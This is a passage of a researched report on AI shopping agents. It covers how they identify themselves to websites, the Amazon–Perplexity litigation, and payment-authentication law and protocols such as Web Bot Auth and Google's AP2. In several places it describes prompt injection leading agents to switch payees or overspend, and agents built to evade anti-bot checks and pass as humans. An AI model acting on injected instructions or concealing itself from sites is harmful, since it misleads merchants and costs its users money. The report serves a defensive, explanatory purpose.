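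The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" under the hacking laws, on the evidence before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for instance if Comet harmed someone. The decision also may not protect agents that work differently. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent used a virtual computer that OpenAI hosted, so a shop would have received its requests from OpenAI's machines. A court might not treat such an agent as the customer's tool, even if it ran the same errand for her as Comet.

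Educated Guesswork shows why where software runs is a poor guide to who is responsible for it. Perplexity could put a smaller AI model on the customer's computer so that the agent worked without any connection to Perplexity, but Amazon would probably object just as much. A company could also send its own requests through customers' browsers without the customers asking it to. Most engineers would say that the company had made those requests, even though they came from the customers' computers.

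### From hacking law to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 21 that Amazon had then returned to the district court with an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, which could matter because they had limited their ruling to the evidence they were given.

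A contract claim fits the dispute better than a hacking claim in one respect, because Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves comes from its Conditions of Use. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* had argued that breaking such conditions is a matter for contract law, not hacking law. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its user terms.

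But the people who agree to those terms are mainly Amazon's customers. If Amazon enforced the terms by closing accounts, it would lose sales and punish people who may never have read the rule. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. If more websites use contracts to restrict access, people could get into legal trouble for visiting a site without first checking its terms. But Amazon had clearly said that it didn't want Comet on its site, and Goldman asks why the law shouldn't support that choice.

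Amazon has meanwhile kept using technical blocks. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

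By Amazon's account, it recognised an agent that had not identified itself, so detection is sometimes possible. The Muse dispute was about more than disclosure, because Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service altogether and blocked Muse after Meta declined. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

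### How an agent can sign a request

Web Bot Auth, the method OpenAI asks shops to recognise, replaces the User-Agent's unsupported description with one that a website can check. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written by staff at Google and Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, explains how it works. The proposal became a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, on September 1, 2026, according to its document history (IETF, 2026). It could still change before it becomes a standard.

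The method depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The operator uses a private key to create signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them but can't create new ones. Suppose the dot from the earlier example wants to open the page for the $138 running shoes:

1. OpenAI has already created the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address, so shops can still recognise its agents if it later replaces the keys.
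2. The dot prepares its request for the page. It adds the address of the public key, a short code that identifies the key, the current time, an expiry time and a tag showing that this is a Web Bot Auth signature.
3. OpenAI's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from these details and the shop's domain name, then attaches it to the request.
4. The shop gets the public key from OpenAI's address, or uses a copy it already has. It checks that the signature matches and has not expired.
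5. The shop decides what to do. It can show the page, limit how many requests it accepts from OpenAI's agents, or refuse them.

The minimum signature must cover the shop's domain but not the page address, so someone who obtained a signed request could reuse the signature elsewhere in the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours and advise operators who want more protection to sign the page address as well. Signing the contents of an order, such as the shoe size and delivery address, requires another field, which is optional in the draft. Encrypted connections already make it hard to intercept or alter a request on its way to the shop, but a shop would need that field to have a signed record of what the agent ordered.

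### What the signature leaves out

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone holding a key published at that address. If the shop knows that the address belongs to OpenAI, it can conclude that OpenAI's software sent it. The shop doesn't learn who the customer is, or that she set a limit of $150. Meunier and Major state that the protocol does not authenticate human users or define authorisation, and that a valid signature is no evidence that an agent is harmless. The signature also doesn't have to identify the dot, so the shop may know only the provider, as a platform would under the draft US AI AGENT Act.

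An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again with a new one. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card with their identity, purpose and expected number of requests. Operators would write their own cards, so a shop would still need some way to check them.

Agents that don't sign their requests are a larger problem. Ordinary browsers don't sign theirs either, so a shop can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. If the shop refused every unsigned request, it would turn away nearly all its human customers along with the undeclared agents. Meunier and Major accept this limit. They designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them, and they let each operator decide whether to sign.

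### How many agents disclose themselves

Few of the best-known agents identified themselves at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used or otherwise prominent agents available by December 31, 2025. The index started with 95 candidates and kept those that could carry out general tasks with little supervision. Twelve were chat assistants, five were agents that operate a browser, computer or phone, and 13 were tools for automating work in companies.

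| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Published a stable User-Agent text and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Used Chrome-like User-Agent text and home or local internet addresses | 6 |
| Signed their requests cryptographically | 1 |

ChatGPT Agent was the one that signed. At the other extreme, the makers of the agent Browser Use advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

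The figure of 21 may be too high. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose themselves without documenting it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The count also covers disclosure to users as well as to websites, and many of the workplace tools rarely visit a shop. The figure for Chrome-like agents is more direct evidence of the problem Amazon describes, although it amounts to only six products. The index's cutoff date was before Muse and OpenAI's dots launched.

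Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and it was also unusually independent. ChatGPT Agent asked the user for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, while Staufer and colleagues found that Comet continued on its own once it had started. A shop can't assume that a person has reviewed an order from such an agent, and if it doesn't know that an agent placed the order, it has no reason to ask whether anyone did.

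Companies that make agents also have a commercial reason not to sign their agents' requests, because signing makes the agents easier to block. Amazon could exclude every agent that signs with OpenAI's key by blocking one address, whereas its barrier against Perplexity's Comet took forensic work and lasted less than a day. These companies therefore need something in return for signing, such as Walmart's agent profiles or the guaranteed access in the draft AI AGENT Act.

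## Payment laws that require a person's approval

Amazon couldn't easily tell whether a customer or Comet had placed an order. The customer's bank can avoid this problem by asking her to approve the payment, and laws in the EU, the UK and India often require this. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to stop thieves from using stolen card details, but they also limit what an agent can spend before a person has to approve. American law has no comparable limit and mostly determines who bears the loss afterward.

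The EU requires strong customer authentication (SCA). The customer has to supply two of three things: something she knows, such as a PIN; something she has, such as her phone; or something she is, such as her face. The law firm Ashurst notes that the EU and UK rules apply when an AI agent starts a payment for someone, unless an exemption covers it. The bank has to authenticate the customer, not the agent. An agent that knows her password and can read her text messages might still pass the check in her place, and the bank's records would then show that she approved the payment.

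### One approval for one amount and one payee

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the detailed rules. Each successful authentication produces a code that the bank accepts only once. Under a requirement called dynamic linking, the bank must show the customer the amount and payee of an online payment, and the code stops working if either changes.

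Suppose the dot finds the running shoes for €138 and its owner approves the payment. If the shop then adds €6 for delivery, her approval doesn't cover €144, and the dot has to ask again. Her approval doesn't cover a different payee either, so an attacker who gets the dot to switch payees after she approves will fail. An attacker who misleads the dot before she approves has a better chance, because she may approve the payment even though her screen shows the attacker's name.

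Dynamic linking doesn't cover what the agent is buying. In Wagman's example of the family holiday, the approval screen could have shown the right airline and price for flights on the wrong weekend.

The rule also makes it difficult to approve a purchase in advance. An instruction to buy running shoes for under €150 contains neither a final price nor a shop. The regulation does let a customer approve a batch of payments with one code that covers the total and the specified payees, but an agent would have to choose the shops and prices before asking. It could, for example, choose shoes for €138, a jacket for €62 and a watch strap for €20, then ask once for approval to pay €220 to three named shops.

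The rules require approval less often for viewing an account than for paying from it. Once a customer has authenticated, her bank can let her check her balance and the last 90 days of payments for up to 180 days without authenticating again. A licensed service that reads accounts for customers gets similar access. A budgeting agent could use such a service for 180 days on a single approval, while an agent that pays bills would need a new approval or an exemption for each payment.

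### When small payments add up

A bank may skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier payments since she last authenticated are within a limit. The bank can use either a total of €100 or a count of five payments as the limit.

Suppose an agent restocks a household's cupboards in €28 orders, and the owner has just authenticated. For both counters, only payments before the current one count toward the limit.

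| Order | Earlier total | Earlier orders | Bank that counts euros | Bank that counts payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | 0 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 2 | €28 | 1 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 3 | €56 | 2 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 4 | €84 | 3 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 5 | €112 | 4 | **Owner must approve** | No approval needed |
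| 6 | €140 | 5 | (counter has restarted) | No approval needed |
| 7 | €168 | 6 | (counter has restarted) | **Owner must approve** |

At the bank that counts euros, the agent can spend €112 before the owner has to approve the fifth order. The most it could spend there between approvals is €130, by spending exactly €100 and then making one more €30 payment. At the other bank, it could make six €30 payments, for a total of €180. Banks can be stricter because the exemption is optional.

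The counters make splitting a large purchase less useful than it is under a simple threshold. Under the €100 counter, 60 orders of €28 would need 12 approvals, so splitting delays the request for approval but doesn't avoid it.

These rules are less useful for supervising an agent. When the owner approves the fifth order, the bank has to show her that order's amount and payee, but it doesn't have to show her the four earlier orders that went through without her approval. If she buys a train ticket for herself and authenticates that payment, the counter restarts, and the agent can spend another €112 before the bank asks her to approve one of its orders. An owner with cards from three banks also has a separate counter at each bank.

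### Larger payments without approval

The €30 exemption would cover few of the purchases people now delegate to agents. Meta said in October that purchases through its Muse agent averaged more than $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*). Payments of that size need either the customer's approval or a different exemption.

Under one exemption, a bank can skip authentication for online payments it judges low-risk if its fraud rate across all online payments of the same type is low enough. For cards, the exemption covers payments up to €100 if fraud is no more than €1.30 per €1,000, up to €250 if it is no more than €0.60, and up to €500 if it is no more than €0.10. The bank must also check each payment for warning signs, including abnormal spending and unusual information about the customer's device or software. An agent that starts ordering from a data centre at 3 a.m. could fail these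 checks until the bank recognises the pattern as normal.

A bank whose fraud rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters must stop using the exemption for the payments affected. If criminals exploited shopping agents on a large scale, customers who have never used one might have to approve more of their own purchases. Banks therefore have a reason to distinguish agents' payments from people's. The regulation already requires them to give each communication session a unique identifier and keep detailed logs, but it doesn't require the identifier to show whether a person or an agent was using the session.

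Another exemption lets a customer put a shop on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and her bank may then let payments to it through without asking her to approve them. Adding or changing a name requires authentication, so an agent can't add an attacker's account on its own. But the exemption sets no spending limit. An agent that orders 40 laptops by mistake from a trusted shop might not trigger a request for approval, unless the bank notices something odd or the customer has set a separate limit.

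Regular payments of the same amount to the same payee need approval only when the series begins. This covers a €12 subscription but not grocery shopping, where the total varies. Companies can also pay without SCA through dedicated systems that consumers can't use, if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. A company's invoice-paying agent might qualify, and the company's own limits would then control its spending.

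Banks take a risk when they skip strong customer authentication (SCA). Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a customer whose bank didn't require SCA bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. This clearly protects her if a thief uses her card. It is less clear whether it protects her if her own agent misunderstands an instruction, because she had told the agent to buy things.

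### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing much of this law with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on it in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). The Council formally adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament still had to approve the text in a second reading before it could become law. The measures would take effect 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. If the EU published the regulation in January 2027, the rules would begin to apply between July and October 2028.

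For agents, the PSR's most important change may be its definition of merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). The shop starts these payments, as when a gym collects a monthly fee from a card, so they don't need SCA. Current EU law doesn't define them, so a payment company might try to classify an agent's purchases as MITs to avoid asking the customer. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that the PSR would rule this out. A customer who has told her agent to buy something has triggered the payment, and the exemption covers only payments made without her involvement. She would also have to give her mandate to the shop, but customers usually give it to the agent.

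Berryman thinks it would still work for the customer to give a standing mandate directly to a shop. For example, she might let her supermarket charge her for whatever her agent orders there, authenticating once when she sets this up online with her bank or card company involved. This would suit an agent that keeps returning to the same supermarket, but it would be of little use to one that searches 50 shops for the cheapest shoes, because she would need a mandate with whichever shop it chose.

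The PSR also makes spending limits and blocking features mandatory, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. Payment companies will have to check that a payee's name matches the account number, and those without robust fraud prevention will have to cover customers' losses. A limit enforced by the bank would hold even if someone manipulated the agent. But a limit on the whole account would also restrict the customer's own payments. Estonia's agent code could solve this problem.

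### India's advance notice and reserved funds

Most digital payments in India need an additional factor of authentication, such as a one-time password. In August 2019 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, published a framework that lets customers authorise recurring card payments in advance. It later extended the framework to UPI, the national system for instant payments between bank accounts.

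The customer authenticates when she sets up the mandate and when she makes the first payment. If the amounts will vary, as with an electricity bill, she also chooses a maximum. Later payments up to a threshold don't need her authentication. The RBI first set this threshold at ₹2,000, then raised it to ₹5,000 and, in June 2022, to ₹15,000. In December 2023 it raised the threshold to ₹100,000 for mutual fund subscriptions, insurance premiums and credit card bills. She must authenticate every payment above the threshold.

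Her bank or card issuer has to notify her of the merchant, amount and date at least 24 hours before each charge, and she can cancel that payment or the whole mandate. If an agent has signed her up for a ₹9,000 course that she doesn't want to continue, she has a day to stop the next charge. The EU's €30 exemption doesn't require this notice. But India's threshold applies to each payment, not to the total across mandates. Ten monthly mandates of ₹14,000 would take ₹140,000 a month without another approval if she ignored all ten notices.

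This arrangement works for bills but not for most shopping. An agent that finds a discounted train ticket can't wait a day to buy it, and each mandate covers only one merchant. In October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, began a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay that let people shop through ChatGPT. The pilot relied partly on a UPI feature that reserves money in advance, which the RBI had announced in December 2022.

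Suppose a customer reserves ₹3,000 for an online grocer and approves this with her UPI PIN. The money stays in her bank account, but she can't spend it on anything else until she releases it. Her agent then places orders for ₹900, ₹1,100 and ₹700, and the grocer collects each amount without asking her for the PIN again. This leaves ₹300, so if the agent tries to place another order for ₹600, the payment fails.

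The reserve caps cumulative spending and restricts it to one payee. It needs no running total across different systems, because the bank has already set the money aside. A manipulated agent could waste ₹3,000 on groceries, but it couldn't send any of that money to a stranger. However, the customer has to decide in advance where the agent will shop and set up a separate reserve for each shop.

UPI Circle, which NPCI introduced in 2024, lets an account holder allow someone else, such as an elderly parent, to pay from the account. The account holder can approve every payment or let the other person spend up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 a month. NPCI designed it for people who trust each other, but the same limits would suit an agent.

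### What the fraud figures show

European data suggest that strong authentication reduces fraud. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in August 2024 that card payments with SCA had lower fraud rates than those without it, and that the rate was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where SCA may not be required. In their next report, in December 2025, they put total payment fraud in the area at €4.2 billion for 2024. They concluded that SCA was still effective but criminals were adapting, often by tricking customers into making the payments themselves.

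The tenfold difference doesn't measure the effect of SCA alone. Payments to shops on other continents differ from domestic ones in many ways, and criminals may choose foreign shops because their checks are weaker. Within Europe, banks skip authentication mainly for payments that already look safe, which should lower fraud among unauthenticated payments. These payments still had more fraud, which is fairly good evidence in favour of SCA.

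None of these figures separate payments by agents from payments by people. They also cover only fraud, so they leave out cases where an agent buys the wrong flights by mistake. They come mostly from a period when the person approving a payment had usually just chosen the product herself. Someone who orders €138 shoes herself will probably notice if the screen shows €1,380 or an unfamiliar name. If her agent chose both the shop and the shoes, she has less to compare the screen with. The criminals' shift toward tricking customers is a bad sign for agents, because prompt injection tricks software in much the same way.

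### Giving an agent your card in the United States

American federal law doesn't set an amount above which a consumer must authenticate an online payment. It relies on liability rules, which determine who bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, and lets banks and card networks choose their own checks.

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A customer who tells her bank about a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50. But a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. In the official commentary's example, a customer is fully liable for payments made by a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what she permitted.

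*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the American law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. If the woman gives an agent her debit card details and it spends $900 on the wrong laptop, the law presumes that she authorised the payment, so she could lose $900, compared with $50 after a theft. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' costly mistakes. Card networks promise that customers won't pay for unauthorised transactions, but that promise may not help her if the payment counts as authorised.

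The law is less clear when a web page tricks the agent into paying a criminal. Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card from the customer by fraud. In such a prompt injection, the thief may never obtain the card. The agent makes the payment with details the customer supplied willingly, so a bank could argue that the exception for theft doesn't apply.

The type of payment makes a large difference, according to Goodwin.

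| How the agent pays | Main rule | Who probably bears the loss if the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer | Regulation E | The consumer, unless she had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments |
| Credit card | Regulation Z | Often the merchant, if the consumer can show that she didn't accept the goods or that they didn't arrive as agreed |
| Wire transfer or company payment | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

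A credit card therefore gives an agent's owner more protection than a debit card, but some of the cost falls on merchants that did nothing wrong. Goodwin expects some customers to claim a failed delivery when they merely dislike what the agent chose. A merchant with many such disputes can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants may be able to negotiate contracts that make the agent's provider cover these losses, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

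Clemens objects in *Agentic Commerce is Coming* that Regulation E would leave consumers without their usual right to dispute an error, whoever made it. For example, an agent might pay a price that a shop had mistakenly listed far too high, which a person would have noticed. Clemens wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the regulation, to clarify that people who authorise an agent don't give up all their rights to have errors corrected. The bankers' association thought in January that government action was unlikely in the short term and suggested private network rules instead.

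### Did the agent exceed its authority?

Goodwin regards the question between the customer and her bank as largely settled. The harder dispute is between the customer and the company that provides her agent, because none of these rules covers how to divide a loss between them. Courts would have to apply general legal principles and look at what she told the agent, how it interpreted her instructions and what records exist.

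A numerical limit would settle disputes about price, but most instructions leave other conditions unstated. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller gave but leaves her one hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. She could argue that she obviously wanted a connection she could make, and the provider could reply that she never set a minimum layover.

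Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to prove what a customer authorised, but a mandate can only prove the conditions written in it. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is also developing a way for shops, banks and networks to see what a customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Goodwin advises providers to specify the type of purchase, amount, merchants and timing, to record what the customer reviewed, and to ask the customer again before an unusual payment. Asking customers to read each shop's terms before every purchase would reduce the risk further, but fewer people would want to use the product.

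Private rules already require some of this. Visa makes companies that offer agent payments register with its network, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. This system is close to the registry in Warner's draft bill, but it already has a gatekeeper that can refuse payments. Visa's rules cover only payments on its own network, and the bankers' association warns that agents may turn to cheaper systems, such as those using stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), which may offer customers less protection. An agent told only to minimise cost would have a reason to choose one.

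### Britain considers new rules

The UK kept the EU's authentication rules after Brexit but is now considering whether to adapt them to agents. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, said it would consider whether payments by agents needed new or different regulation. Payment Expert (2026) called this a notable step beyond the FCA's usual policy of applying existing rules to new technology. The government went further in July, consulting on whether to change the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*.

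In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and how they carry out transactions (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). That would put IDs and delegated authority under one regulator, whereas Estonia's bill mainly covers IDs.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, sets out what the regulator expects in the meantime. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents, and what liability they would take on if they did. A technology company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider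 if its agent does something that requires authorisation, such as providing payment services.

On November 30, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits and has described good and poor practice for firms. For now, British banks have to decide for themselves how to recognise an agent, so one bank could refuse an agent's £80 payment while another accepts it, even if both customers gave their agents the same instructions.

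## Signed spending mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

European law ties a customer's approval to one amount and one payee, so an agent that has found something to buy usually has to go back to her for approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets her sign a mandate in advance that sets the conditions of a purchase. The agent shows the mandate to the shop and the payment companies, which can check the purchase against it while she is away. AP2 doesn't exempt anyone from the authentication rules, so her bank may still ask her to approve the payment.

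Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with an "intent mandate" for the customer's rules and a "cart mandate" for the purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2, from April 28, 2026, reorganises the mandates and adds support for purchases made in the customer's absence. Google donated the protocol the same day to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, according to the company's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

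### Two mandates, open or closed

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the payment companies check the Payment Mandate, which covers how the agent may pay. Either can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

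| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The customer |
| Open Payment Mandate | Price range, allowed payees and cards, dates, any budget for repeated purchases | The customer |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The merchant's signed offer, with the items and price | The customer if she is present, otherwise the agent |
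| Closed Payment Mandate | The exact amount, payee and card | The customer if she is present, otherwise the agent |

The customer signs on an approval screen that must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The merchant's and payment companies' checks must also run on ordinary code, even if the merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers. These rules exist because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and so treats every AI agent as a potential attacker.

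### A purchase the customer approves herself

One of the documentation's sample purchases is a pet rabbit for $150. With the customer present, it would go like this:

1. The agent puts the rabbit in a cart. The merchant signs an offer with the item and price, which commits it to fulfilling the order.
2. The agent picks one of the customer's cards from her credential provider, a company such as a digital wallet that holds her payment details.
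3. The agent drafts both closed mandates. Each contains the same short code, which software calculates from the merchant's signed offer. Any change to the offer would produce a different code.
4. The approval screen shows one Adult Holland Lop rabbit and a total of $150. The customer approves with her fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both mandates.
5. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token. The agent gives the merchant this token and the Checkout Mandate.
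6. The merchant compares the mandate with its cart, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. Both return signed receipts.

If the agent tried to buy two rabbits for $300 instead, the merchant would have to sign a new offer and the old mandates would no longer match it. The EU's dynamic linking similarly protects the amount and payee, but AP2 also ties the approval to the goods. The AP2 documentation acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job when the customer is present, since she can see the final cart there too.

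### A purchase within a limit she signed earlier

Another sample purchase is a pair of gold sneakers. The agent first has to tell the customer what it thinks she wants. She then signs two open mandates that allow the agent to buy one pair of SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, in a women's size 9, from one named merchant, for no more than $200. Both mandates expire after an hour.

The agent finds the shoes for $199 and gets the merchant's signed offer. Because the customer has left, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own private key. Her open mandates contain the matching public key, so another program that copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key.

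The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the wallet, which compares $199 with the $200 limit, checks the payee and issues a token. The merchant receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates and checks the shoe, the size and the quantity. If the merchant had added $6 for delivery, the total would have been $205 and the wallet would have had to refuse the payment.

A merchant can also require the customer to return to confirm the purchase, for example if she didn't choose a specific product. The merchant's software must treat any condition in a mandate that it can't interpret as failed. The merchant can then ask the customer to approve the final cart herself.

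An open mandate with a $200 limit normally covers one purchase, but a manipulated agent might try to use it five times and spend $995. Under AP2, the agent may reuse the mandate only if it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The agent's provider has to enforce this rule with ordinary code that the language model can't override. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may also reject duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The customer's $200 limit therefore depends partly on her agent's provider.

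### What each company can check

AP2 gives each company only the information it needs.

| Company | What it can check | What it doesn't need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The items, the quantity and whether the cart has changed | The customer's price limit |
| Wallet and card network | The amount, payee, card, expiry date and any budget | The items |
| Merchant's payment processor | Whether the payment belongs to this order | The items |
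| Card issuer | Whether an agent took part, if the payment message includes this | The items |

This division protects the customer's privacy. It may also save her money, because a merchant that knew she would pay up to $200 might raise a price of $180. A merchant that processes its own payments could still see the limit.

The card issuer may have the least information for judging a payment. AP2 does not require it to run any checks, although other companies may send it the Payment Mandate or a signal that an agent took part. The issuer can then ask the customer to approve the payment through its usual security check.

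In a dispute, a card network can match the two mandates with the receipts because they share the code from the merchant's offer. If the signed offer was for size 9 sneakers and a size 8 arrives, the customer can show that the merchant made the mistake. If she wears an 8 but approved a 9 without noticing, and a 9 arrives, the same record supports the merchant. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records or how the network would retrieve them, and payment law still determines who bears the loss.

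The evidence is weaker if the customer's dispute is with her agent's provider. AP2 lets her sign with a digital credential from an outside organisation, but it also lets the provider sign for her after she approves on its screen. The provider's signature shows only that the provider claims she approved, and the provider controls both the screen and the signing key.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent could provide better evidence. It links the customer's identity, her instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that issuers, networks and merchants can check this record without relying on any company's private logs. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has given it to FIDO.

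### Bad bargains and vague instructions

A signature proves that the customer agreed to the terms, but she may still get a bad deal. The $199 purchase passes every check even if another shop sells the same sneakers for $120. AP2 is designed on the assumption that a manipulated agent may choose badly, and it relies on the limits to contain the damage.

Those limits have to be conditions that software can check. In one of AP2's examples, a customer wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A Payment Mandate can include the $1,000 limit, but a Checkout Mandate can't include "close to the main stage" because version 0.2 defines only two conditions for what an agent may buy, a list of merchants and a list of items. The agent would have to list every acceptable seat in advance, or someone would have to define a new condition that the ticket seller's software could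 process.

The woman who wants running shoes for under $150 has the same problem. Her agent could search first and list 40 acceptable pairs, but it would then have done most of the shopping before she signed. If the agent leaves out the list, the mandate lets it buy anything up to $150 from the permitted shops, including a $140 tent. The agent drafts the mandate, so she has to notice on the approval screen that the list is missing.

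None of these checks happen at a shop that doesn't use AP2. The shop's system can reply that it doesn't support mandates, and the agent can then send the customer to an ordinary checkout. But if the agent has her card details and fills in the checkout form itself, the shop won't compare the order with anything she signed.

AP2 is still at an early stage, and the sample agents in its *Frequently Asked Questions* use mock payment companies. Google expects the protocol to become critical when people delegate whole purchases, but many people aren't ready to do that. In a PYMNTS survey, 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

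### Payment tokens for agents

Visa and Mastercard can limit an agent's spending even at shops that don't support mandates. Under Visa Intelligent Commerce, the agent gets its own payment token, and the customer confirms her instruction with a passkey, a login key stored on her device. She can set a dollar limit, restrict the agent to certain merchant categories or ask for an approval prompt, and Visa loads these settings into its payment network, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*.

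Visa says the agent can enter the token in a shop's guest checkout or an ordinary web form. The charge must still pass through Visa's network, so Visa can refuse a $170 payment under a $150 limit. According to VentureBeat, Visa also receives information about each agent transaction in real time, which it can use to enforce the limits and help settle disputes. Mastercard's similar "Agentic Tokens" let it recognise an agent's payments, including recurring ones, and apply the customer's limits.

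| | AP2 mandate | Card network's agent token |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Where the merchant and payment companies support AP2 | Ordinary online checkouts that take the network's cards |
| Who checks the price limit | The wallet and, where involved, the card network | The card network |
| Control over what the agent buys | Specific items, if the mandate lists them | Categories of merchant |

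The token gives weaker control over what the agent buys. Limiting it to sports shops would stop the agent from buying a television at an electronics store, but not from buying the $140 tent. An AP2 wallet can also combine the two methods by sending the Payment Mandate to the card network and getting back a token for that purchase.

Caps on total spending are harder to enforce under either method. AP2's budget condition covers all purchases made with the same mandate, but if the mandate allows two cards from different wallets, each wallet may have a record of only its own share of the spending. Visa and Mastercard likewise see only payments on their own networks.

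In September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework that addresses this problem for card payments. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared record of what the customer authorised and how much of it the agent has used. Suppose a customer sets a monthly grocery budget of $300. Her agent spends $180 with one card and then tries to spend $150 with another. With the shared record, the second card's issuer could see that the total would reach $330 and refuse the payment. EMVCo took comments until September 30 and may turn the framework into specifications.

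AP2's budget condition also needs clearer units. The documentation defines the price range in cents, so its $200 limit is written as 20000, but the example budget appears to be in dollars. A programmer who entered a $200 budget as 20000 could authorise $20,000.

### Know your agent

A bank or shop may want to know who runs an agent as well as what the agent may spend. AP2 leaves identifying the operator to other systems, because its designers wanted the spending limits to hold even for an agent that nobody trusts.

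Banks must identify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and payment companies now want similar "know your agent" checks. Zhuoqun Bian of the Chinese technology company Ant Digital Technologies says in *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) that these checks would establish who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it.

In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, which connects digital wallets to merchants, began work on a common framework. They want to link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, test it against shared security and behaviour requirements, and keep monitoring its transactions, according to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026). They will work through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

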